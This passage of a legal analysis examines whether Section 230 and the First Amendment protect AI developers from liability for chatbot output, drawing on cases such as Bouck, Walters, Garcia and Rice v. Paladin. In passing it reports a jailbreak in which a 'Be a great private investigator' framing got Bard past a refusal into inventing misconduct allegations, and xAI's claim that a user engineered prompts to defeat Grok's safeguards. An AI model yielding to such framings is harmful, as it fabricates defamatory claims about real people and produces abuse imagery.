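Miers also argues that ChatGPT is a neutral tool because, unlike the menus on Roommates.com, it does not ask users for unlawful input, and because OpenAI has trained it to refuse many unlawful requests. She accepts that OpenAI would probably lose Section 230 protection if it deliberately programmed ChatGPT to give unlawful answers.

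Finally, she argues that a model reworks other people's writing, much as a search engine does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google for the text snippets its software displays under search results. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal trial court in New Jersey applied the same protection to autocomplete. The court reasoned that if Google suggests the word "criminal" after someone's name, this shows "only that other websites and users have connected" the two.

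The comparison with the comment box is weaker than Miers suggests. Roommates.com published the words its users typed, but a chatbot publishes text that the model generates. If a man asks what his neighbour has been accused of and the model invents a theft, the accusation comes from the model, even though he chose the topic. Even a user with bad intentions may supply only a request. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok was under scrutiny around the world for generating sexually explicit images of people who had not consented. A user who asks for such an image supplies the idea, but the model makes the image.

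The search comparison also has a limit, which Miers herself seemed to recognise when she wrote that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest". A snippet comes from a page the user can open, and an autocomplete suggestion reflects what people have typed or published, but a model's sentence may correspond to nothing anyone has written.

The neutral tool argument has more support in the case law, but only from cases where the unlawful part came from an outsider. If the tool itself produces the unlawful part, treating everyone's prompts alike does not make someone else the author. Congress passed Section 230 so that a service could screen material without losing its protection, so some critics would go too far in saying that OpenAI's safety training proves it controls the content. Still, the training Miers describes determines which requests the model refuses, and the dispute is about who wrote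 the answers it gives.

Miers also argues that developers cannot anticipate every prompt and that small developers could not afford the lawsuits. A plaintiff could deliberately prompt a model to produce a defamatory statement and then sue over it, turning the chatbot into a "personal perpetual litigation machine". Perault shares much of this concern, although he thinks the statute offers no protection. He expects developers to restrict their models heavily and suppress lawful speech in the process. These practical concerns are good reasons for Congress to consider a new law, but they do little to show that the 1996 law already covers model output.

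Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, seems to have moved partly in this direction. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she says that "we'll eventually need a new kind of immunity" designed for generative AI and its "mixed authorship". She still opposes a blanket rule that Section 230 never covers AI. At a Cato Institute conference in February 2026, she warned that such a rule could affect long-standing practices far beyond chatbots, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). She also told the conference that training a chatbot to tell which content is appropriate involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions". That remark supports a company's claim that the output is its own speech, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company only passes on the words of others. SiliconANGLE (2026)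 reported her comment that "the spirit of Section 230 is dead", by which she meant that even services hosting other people's content could no longer count on its protection.

### Between quotation and invention

Carson and Miers (in 2023) each give one answer for all chatbots, but Henderson and colleagues think the answer depends on how a system produces its text. Their spectrum runs from extractive systems, which copy passages word for word from identifiable sources, to generative systems, which compose new text from learned patterns. The closer a system is to a search engine, the more likely Section 230 is to protect it.

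They conclude from this that a model that only predicts text, which it learned to do from a large part of the internet, will often lack protection because it produces new content. It may have a better claim to protection when it repeats a passage from its training data or reuses content from examples the user supplies. A system that can only quote has the best claim.

Retrieval-augmented generation falls between these designs. The system searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them. The result resembles a long search snippet, but the model can add claims that appear in none of the pages. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. A citation can make the problem worse by making an invented claim look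 authoritative.

The kind of human feedback used in training may also affect protection. A company that pays contractors to write ideal answers and trains its model to imitate them looks more like one writing its own material. If it relies on ratings from ordinary users instead, more of the influence comes from third parties. A developer can therefore weaken its claim to Section 230 protection by taking more care over what its model writes. Protection may also differ between the company that runs a chatbot and the company that made the model. Henderson and colleagues think HuggingFace Chat, which hosted only models from outside developers, probably had protection even if those developers did not.

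EFF (2026) draws a similar line in a one-page guide. It would apply Section 230 when an AI tool "simply aggregates existing information", even if that information is defamatory, but not when the tool fabricates something harmful. It acknowledges a large grey area where the output combines the user's input with the model's.

The law firm Crowell & Moring is more cautious, perhaps because it is advising companies that could be sued. The firm's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) mostly warns of where Section 230's protections for generative AI may stop, although its subtitle is about how they "extend" to the technology. It compares a protected platform to a pipe that carries other people's water, and a platform that generates text to a pipe whose owner adds his own water. The firm advises its clients to keep hosting separate from generating and to label what their AI writes. Its examples of risky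 features include summaries of customer reviews, which many shopping sites would consider harmless.

Three weeks later, the law firm Crowell & Moring considered how Section 230 applies to personalised feeds. In August 2026, Judge Davila, a federal trial judge in California, had refused to block a state law restricting such feeds for children. He described them as a mirror of each user's interests and held that they were not the platforms' own expression. The firm infers that a feed of this kind should keep its Section 230 protection because it only passes on what users post. A feature that generates something new might be protected by neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment. Davila did not discuss Section 230, and the platforms have appealed.

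How much a system copies is a clue to who is responsible for the harm, but it is not the legal test. A system can make a quotation misleading by cutting it in the wrong place, and it can restate a user's threat in entirely new words, so it helps to look at particular answers.

### Six answers, from a quotation to a plan

Suppose the station attacker asks how to load his gun, and the chatbot quotes a paragraph from the manufacturer's manual with a link. The argument against protection fails here because the model did not write the sentences. Henderson and colleagues, EFF and Miers would all treat this answer as protected, and it resembles the snippet that Schnapper conceded was protected.

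Section 230 protection is less certain when a quotation changes the source's meaning. Henderson and colleagues found that when someone searched for what to do during a seizure, Google displayed a medical website's list of things *not* to do as if it were the advice. They suspect that a court might deny protection because Google's cut created the dangerous meaning, even though every word came from the website. In *O'Kroley*, however, Google won even though its snippet ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, which made the plaintiff appear to be involved in a case about indecency with a child.

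Next, the attacker asks when the concourse is fullest. The chatbot finds the railway's passenger figures and restates them accurately, again with a link. The argument against protection is right that the model wrote the sentence this time, but weak in concluding that the developer is therefore responsible. Only the figures are useful to the attacker, and the railway published those, so rewording them adds nothing harmful. Crowell & Moring's warning about review summaries shows that lawyers do not regard this as settled. But EFF's view fits the material contribution test better, at least when the reader can check the answer against its source.

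The result changes if the summary adds a falsehood. After the shooting, a newspaper names a bystander as a witness, but a chatbot summarising the article calls him a suspect, and he sues the developer for libel. Miers's comparison with search fails because the article contains no such accusation, and her argument from the prompt fails because the user only asked what the article said. The model's equal treatment of all articles does not help the developer, because the libel is the one word the model got wrong. This is the clearest case for denying protection, since the chatbot has done much the same as the editor in the Roommates.com opinion who deletes the word "not".

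A prompt that pushes the model toward an accusation makes the Section 230 question harder, though probably not by much. Henderson and colleagues asked Google's chatbot Bard what Peter Henderson had been accused of, and Bard declined to answer. When they began the prompt with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed and false allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations. They had encouraged an accusation, but Bard supplied all the details. A user who dictates the false story and asks the model only to polish it would be much closer to the author of an ordinary post.

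Translation shows why new wording alone cannot decide the question. If a man writes a threatening letter to a witness in English and has a chatbot translate it into Spanish, the Spanish sentences are new, so the letter belongs near the generative end of a spectrum from copying to composing. But the threat is the man's own. The case against protection again fails because composing the Spanish wording does not make the developer responsible for the threat. The statute also includes "translate" in its list of things a provider's software may do with content, although on Stewart's reading that list determines only who is eligible for protection. If the model mistranslated a polite letter into a threat, the developer would be in the same position as it was with the false summary.

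Role-play divides the responsibility more evenly. The attacker asks the chatbot to play an old comrade and tells it he is having doubts, and the character urges him to go through with the shooting. If he had dictated that speech, the developer could fairly compare the chatbot to a comment box. If he only set the scene, the model supplied the encouragement, so the developer cannot rely on the premise that his prompt supplied the unlawful part. The search comparison also gives the developer little help, because the character is not quoting or summarising a source. The developer can still say that he chose the fiction, but partial responsibility is enough under the statute, so his share does not cancel the developer's. The developer's position is even worse if it wrote the character.

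The hardest case is a tailored plan. The attacker describes his aim, and the chatbot works out when he should arrive, where he should stand and how long he will have before the police come. Each fact may be available on some public website. The developer's best argument is that the same model would plan a school trip the same way, and that only the attacker's purpose makes this plan dangerous. That kind of argument can succeed in a libel case, because the user may have supplied the entire false statement. But the station victims are suing over help, and the chatbot helped by selecting the facts and arranging them to suit the attacker's purpose. No website contained that arrangement, and the attacker asked the chatbot because he didn't have it. The premise that the model only recombines other people's text therefore fails, even if every fact in the plan came from someone else.

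The developer has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection if the attacker never reveals his aim and asks only ordinary questions over several evenings, as in the original station case. Each answer may then be just an accurate summary of a public page, and the attacker assembles the plan himself. It would also be harder for the victims to prove that the developer knowingly helped him.

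## How courts have ruled on generated content so far

No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called the protection of AI products that summarise or transform content "an issue of first impression", one that courts had yet to resolve. The closest rulings come from trial judges, mostly in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The most important of these concern Meta's advertising software, which can write new text at a customer's request, though it is not a chatbot.

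### Advertisements that Meta's software helped to write

Scammers ran Facebook ads in which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest seemed to endorse sham cryptocurrency investments. He sued Meta for negligence and for misusing his name and likeness, among other claims, and Meta moved to dismiss under Section 230. Forrest replied that Meta's software altered the ads to attract more attention, so Meta decided how they finally looked.

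In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Judge Pitts refused to dismiss the case because the two sides disputed Meta's role in creating the ads, and he could not resolve that dispute from the complaint. He did not hold that Meta had developed the ads. The dispute was enough to defeat the motion to dismiss because Section 230 is an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to show applies. As the same court explained in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), plaintiffs can defeat such a motion by alleging facts that could affect whether the defence applies.

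*Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) went further. The plaintiffs had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Ads on Facebook and Instagram had led them to groups on Meta's WhatsApp, where scammers persuaded them to buy. They sued Meta for negligence and for aiding and abetting fraud, among other claims. They alleged that the scammers had built the ads with three Meta tools, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describes in long extracts from the ruling. Flexible Format chose the images, the layout and where each ad appeared. Dynamic Creative recombined the advertiser's pictures, text and buttons for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text. The plaintiffs counted at least 86 variations of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America analyst.

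Chief Judge Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at the pleading stage, relying most heavily on Meta's ad tool Advantage+ Creative. He described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist requested an ad asking whether people were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced ads with that line, but also ads that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Meta argued that its tools were neutral. He replied that Section 230 lets a service "structure the information provided by users" but not "create the information itself" (quoted in the blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026).

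This reasoning weakens the argument that the person who writes a prompt is the author of the answer. In the Reuters experiment, the user supplied the fraudulent promise and the software only elaborated on it, yet Seeborg still attributed the elaboration to Meta. A chatbot user who asks an open question supplies much less. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) calls the decision unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful ad when a customer used the platform's AI tool to generate it.

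Still, Bouck is limited evidence of how a chatbot case would end. The experiment showed what the tool could write but not what it wrote for these scammers, and Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also read Forrest as accepting that changing an ad's appearance to drive engagement can be a sufficient contribution. That reading has looked weaker since April 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held in the Rohingya case that rewarding whatever attracts attention is not a material contribution. This weakness does not affect the part of Bouck that matters for chatbots, which concerns newly written text.

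Seeborg ruled for Meta in Suddeth on the same day, dismissing the complaint but giving the plaintiffs 21 days to amend it. John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, found his name, photograph and invented quotations in ads for another Chinese stock, which lost about 90% of its value within minutes in July 2025. He and other impersonated professionals argued that Meta had developed the ads by using its algorithms to show them to more people. They did not allege that Meta's software had written any of the content. Seeborg called their argument "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent the endorsements.

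The two rulings give plaintiffs a strong reason to allege that a model wrote something. Suddeth also limits failure-to-warn claims as a way around Section 230. The plaintiffs said Meta should have warned users about known scams, but Seeborg held that a service has no duty to warn merely because outsiders use it for illegal purposes. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, that duty arises only if the service knows of a conspiracy that operates independently of its publishing. The station victims would struggle to meet that condition if the developer's only knowledge came from the attacker's chats, although they could reply that a chatbot's answers are not publishing in the relevant sense.

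### What else Seeborg decided in Bouck

Seeborg also allowed the aiding-and-abetting claim to proceed. California law required the plaintiffs to show that Meta knew of the fraud and gave it substantial assistance. Meta argued that it had not known what the ads contained because its ad review relied heavily on automated systems. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use that software. He thought the ads were so ridiculous that a jury could infer actual knowledge if they had passed Meta's review. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad that combined a celebrity, a secret chat room and a promise of enormous wealth.

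If the same reasoning applied to a chatbot, a developer might know about a planned attack as soon as the user described it, even if no employee read the conversation. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge never seriously examined when a machine "knows" something. This is a serious gap in the ruling, because Seeborg assessed the ads as a person would see them, but the plaintiffs had not shown that any person at Meta had seen them.

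On 11 June 2026, Seeborg dismissed Bouck under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, a federal statute that bars many class actions brought under state law over false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had defeated the Section 230 defence by saying that Meta helped write the false ads. Meta now argued that this made the case a securities suit over Meta's own false statements, and Seeborg agreed. In July another judge of the same court followed him in two similar cases. None of these rulings retracts what Seeborg said about generative AI, but Bouck ended before anyone could establish how much of the text Meta's software had written. The statute would not affect a suit by shooting victims.

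In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), also from the Northern District of California, the court held that X did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate content. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found no authority for the view that Section 230 excludes platforms that use AI. The ruling is consistent with *Bouck* because software that removes a post adds nothing to what users have written, whereas Advantage+ Creative wrote sentences of its own. A chatbot developer could cite *Ryan* to defend an automatic filter, but not the chatbot's answers.

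### Suits over false accusations

The first important American ruling on chatbot libel did not mention Section 230, although libel suits should be a good test of the law, since Congress enacted it after a libel case against an online service. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling the group's money, but Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court.

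In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on several grounds. She held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he gave it and OpenAI warned users about errors. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the knowing falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth that a public figure must prove, and that he had no damages to recover.

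OpenAI won without relying on Section 230, so the court did not decide whether someone else provided ChatGPT's answer. Its reasoning would not help much in the station case either, because a warning that an answer may be wrong makes people less likely to believe a libel but doesn't make accurate instructions for an attack less useful.

A suit against Google is a more direct test. In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company blamed AI Overview, which places a generated summary above Google's search results. Wolf River and four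 of its officers sued Google for defamation in March 2025. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* recounts their allegation that Google cited numerous sources, none of which reported any such suit.

If that allegation is true, Google's software added a false accusation that was not in the pages it summarized, like the chatbot in the bystander hypothetical. Google could compare the summary to the search snippets that courts have protected, but it would have to point to someone else who made the accusation. The case has produced no reported ruling on Section 230, and Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* describes it as pending.

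### The suits over images made by Grok

The Grok suits raise the authorship question about images. Users of X could tag the chatbot in a public post and ask it to edit a photograph, and Grok would post the result in reply. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people who say that Grok sexualised images of them. One, a woman from South Carolina, says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January 2026 and found an altered version online the next day. Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a separate suit in March. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies that suit as a possible test of Section 230. In November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized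 Images*).

Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI in New York in January, argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not protect the company because what Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reported. Seeborg's reasoning supports her. When a user types "Remove her clothes", the model draws the body that makes the picture a sexual deepfake. The two states may have an even stronger argument. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), they allege that the company designed part of Grok for this purpose. That would bring the case closer to the menus on Roommates.com, although a setting for lawful nudity does not by itself require anyone to make unlawful images.

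None of these suits has yet produced a reported ruling on Section 230, and xAI's reported arguments in the class action don't involve it. xAI has asked to move the case to Texas, citing X's terms of service, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The case is before Judge Pitts, who decided Forrest. If it stays with him and xAI raises Section 230, he will have to decide how his earlier reasoning about ads applies to a model that generates all of the harmful part of an image.

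xAI has set out its view of who is responsible in a suit of its own. In July 2026, it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is thought to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI says he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), it wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims, under a clause in the terms of service. This resembles Miers's argument that the user creates the content, but xAI is making it through a contract. Even if the man has to reimburse xAI, Section 230 would not protect xAI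 unless he alone was responsible for creating the images.

### Which companies have invoked Section 230

Meta invoked Section 230 in *Forrest*, *Bouck* and *Suddeth*. OpenAI won *Walters* without relying on it, but in November 2025 listed it among its defences in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's suicide.

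Musk's companies have also varied their legal arguments, even within Minnesota. X Corp. argued that Section 230 overrides a state law against sharing some election deepfakes, but Judge Provinzino rejected the claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In July 2026, xAI challenged another Minnesota law, which bans AI "nudification" technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as the suit's only legal theory. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, but an appeals court temporarily blocked it on 2 October, according to MPR News's *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

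xAI's lawyers may well think Section 230 protects a company that hosts deepfakes but not one that makes them, but leaving out the argument doesn't show that they do. X had already lost with it in the same federal court, which would be reason enough to drop it. Character.AI's reasons for omitting it are also unclear. The company calls its chatbot's answers protected speech and may not want to tell the same judge that they are someone else's words, even though the rules allow it to argue both. It may also want to avoid setting a precedent that Section 230 does not apply.

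OpenAI listed Section 230 as a defence in Raine, but this is equally weak evidence of how confident it is in that defence. Defendants routinely include every defence they might need in their first answer to a complaint, because they can lose any they leave out. A motion to dismiss arguing that Section 230 covers ChatGPT's output would be better evidence, since OpenAI would have to explain who else provided that output.

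Even some lawyers who defend platforms see the trend. Jonathan Blavin, a partner at Munger, Tolles & Olson, was among the lawyers for the companies in the Ninth Circuit appeal over addictive social media. In July 2026, he and a colleague wrote that courts seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 on a motion to dismiss when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content, according to the firm's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Their examples were Forrest and Bouck, so the trend they describe is based on a few rulings from one court.

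### Why an appeal may take years

Two weeks after that article, on 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in the social media litigation. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, which would let a defendant avoid trial altogether.

Judge Nguyen's opinion was based on the collateral order doctrine, which permits an immediate appeal only if a ruling meets three conditions. The ruling must conclusively settle the disputed question, the question must be separate from the merits, and a later appeal must be too late to protect the right at stake. The ruling Meta appealed met none of these conditions. The trial judge had said she might reconsider Section 230 later, and she could not apply it without examining what the plaintiffs alleged. Meta could also raise the defence again after final judgment.

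Meta pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had sometimes called Section 230 an "immunity from suit". Nguyen replied that the court had used the phrase loosely and had never decided the point. She wrote that Congress says so when it wants to spare defendants a trial, as it did in a law on charitable gift annuities that mentions the burden of discovery and trial. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have squarely addressed the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

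EFF calls the result "absurd" and compares Section 230 to qualified immunity, which lets government officials appeal immediately because the public benefits when they can act without fear of lawsuits. But Nguyen's reading is better, because the Supreme Court requires an explicit guarantee against trial or an interest of comparable importance for such an appeal, and § 230(c)(1) only limits how courts may treat a service.

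A chatbot developer that loses a Section 230 motion in a federal court in California can ask to appeal immediately, but both the trial judge and the Ninth Circuit must agree. State courts, where plaintiffs have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, have their own rules on early appeals.

Plaintiffs, by contrast, can appeal at once if a judge accepts the defence and dismisses the whole case, because the dismissal is a final judgment. The first appellate decision on chatbots may therefore come from a case that a developer won in the trial court.

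## Whether the First Amendment protects generated instructions

A developer that loses its Section 230 defence can still argue that the First Amendment protects its model's output. Congress could rewrite Section 230 to exclude chatbots, but it could not take away a developer's First Amendment rights. The amendment limits the use of government power, which includes a court ordering a company to pay for harm caused by words. The Supreme Court has applied it to private libel suits since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

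### Two meanings of "the company's speech"

Whether a model's answer counts as the developer's own speech matters under both Section 230 and the First Amendment, with opposite effects. A developer that is at least partly responsible for creating the answer loses Section 230's protection for it. If the developer expresses something through the answer, however, it gains a claim to First Amendment protection, though that claim may still fail because the Constitution leaves some speech unprotected.

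A defendant may plead inconsistent defences, so it can argue both that the words are another's and that they are its own protected speech. The two positions seem to conflict, but whether they really do depends on the answer in dispute.

A developer can claim both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection when its chatbot quotes someone else. If the chatbot gives a person planning to attack a station a paragraph from the gun manufacturer's manual, the manufacturer wrote the words, and the developer can still claim that choosing the passage was an editorial judgement. The two defences are harder to combine when the model composes a plan. To show that the plan is its own expression, the developer would point to its training methods and its written rules for the model's behaviour, but these are also evidence that it helped create the plan, which weakens its Section 230 defence. The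 developer could reply that it expresses its values only in the chatbot's tone and refusals, and that the dangerous part came from the user, but it would then have no expression of its own in the part the victims are suing over.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by relying on its users' rights instead of its own. A bookseller can consistently say that it did not write a book and that its customers have a right to read it. A federal judge in Florida accepted part of this argument in a case about a teenager's suicide.

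### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters generated by a language model, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He had romantic and sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what it would say if he could "come home right now". The reply was "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

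Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on similar models. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. The company replied that the First Amendment barred all of them. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the think tank AEI, describes two of the company's arguments. One was that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability suits that blame media companies for harmful speech. The other was that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

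In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed, but agreed that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of its young male customers, because the law let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men. Conway considered Character Technologies a similar vendor because the suit sought to restrict what the company could distribute.

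She then considered whether its users were receiving speech at all. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had to explain how they were alike. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and the company had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She drew on Moody, where Justice Barrett had asked in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which posts those are. Conway thought the characters' output was closer to that example, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

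Judge Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, but free speech advocates still objected. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Conway's reasoning is weakest where it moves from users' rights to Justice Barrett's question of whether a platform expresses itself when software removes posts. A reader's right to receive information should not depend on whether anyone at the company chose each sentence, since a person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule can learn from the answer either way. Conway herself quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

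*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of what First Amendment role the defendants have if they are not the listeners and do not claim to be the publishers. Conway's answer was that they are vendors defending their customers' access. But a vendor's argument is only as strong as its customers' interest in what it supplies. Travellers and gun owners have a strong interest in timetables and safety instructions, and would suffer if developers refused every question an attacker might also ask. The station attacker has no comparable right to a plan for killing people. Listeners' rights therefore protect ordinary answers much better than they protect a tailored plan.

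Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, since product liability law generally does not cover ideas and words. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its defects, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from ideas expressed in it. She also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. Garcia alleged that Google knew from its own research that such models were dangerous, and that it supplied computing services tailored to the needs of the app's developer.

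The case never produced an appellate ruling on chatbots and free speech, so Conway's order remains one trial judge's provisional view. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed an early appeal, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

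### Speech that the Constitution does not protect

Even if higher courts decide that chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect a particular answer. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may not punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking unless the words are directed to inciting imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. Hardly anything in the station attacker's chats would meet that test, because he was planning over several evenings and most of the answers gave him information without urging him to do anything. If *Brandenburg* applied to instructions, the developer would probably win.

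Courts apply a different rule when someone uses words to commit a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), unionised ice distributors picketed a company to force it into an illegal business arrangement. Justice Black wrote that a state may outlaw conduct that is partly "initiated, evidenced, or carried out" through language. Lawyers call such language speech integral to criminal conduct. Without a rule like this, the government could not punish blackmail, perjury or price-fixing agreements.

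In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), an appeals court case about a murder manual, Judge Luttig collected decisions that apply this principle to instructions. In one of them, *United States v. Freeman* (1985), a tax protester had spoken at seminars and helped people file false returns. The Ninth Circuit allowed him to raise a First Amendment defense for his general attacks on the tax laws, but not for his help with particular returns. The same court extended the principle to software in *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), where the defendants had distributed a program for recording and analysing sports bets. The court found the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep First Amendment protection.

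The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had taken money from hundreds of immigrants by falsely promising that they could become citizens through adult adoption. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to enter or live in the country unlawfully. He argued that the law was invalid because it would also punish someone who advised an undocumented relative to stay. The Court upheld the law by reading "encourages or induces" to cover only soliciting a particular unlawful act or intentionally helping with one. Victims can cite *Hansen* to show that the First Amendment does not protect intentional help just because it consists of words. The case also helps developers, because the Court relied on the intent requirement in upholding the law.

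Victims who cannot prove intent will rely on negligence or product liability, but *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is an obstacle to both. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, claiming that the book contained misleading information. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The court worried that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

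Winter applies imperfectly to chatbots. Putnam bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it, whereas a developer whose model composes an answer is closer to an author. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product too. A chatbot can be used like an encyclopedia, but it is also software. The victims in the station case also complain that the information was accurate enough to help the attacker, not that it was wrong.

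### The murder manual in Rice v. Paladin

Paladin, a mail-order publisher, began selling *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in 1983. The book taught readers how to find clients, kill people and conceal the crime, and about 13,000 people bought it. James Perry ordered a copy in January 1992, along with a Paladin book on making silencers. Lawrence Horn later hired him to murder Horn's former wife, Mildred, and their eight-year-old son, Trevor, who was quadriplegic. Horn wanted the $2 million held in trust for Trevor from a settlement over his injuries. On 3 March 1993, Perry killed Mildred, Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Luttig's opinion matches Perry's actions to the book's advice point by point, from the fee he took in advance to how he got rid of the gun.

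The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Both sides agreed on a set of facts solely for a motion to decide whether the First Amendment gave Paladin a complete defence. Paladin conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals. It also conceded that it "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use it to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families accepted that Paladin also wanted to sell to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasised about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had no specific knowledge of what Perry and Horn were planning.

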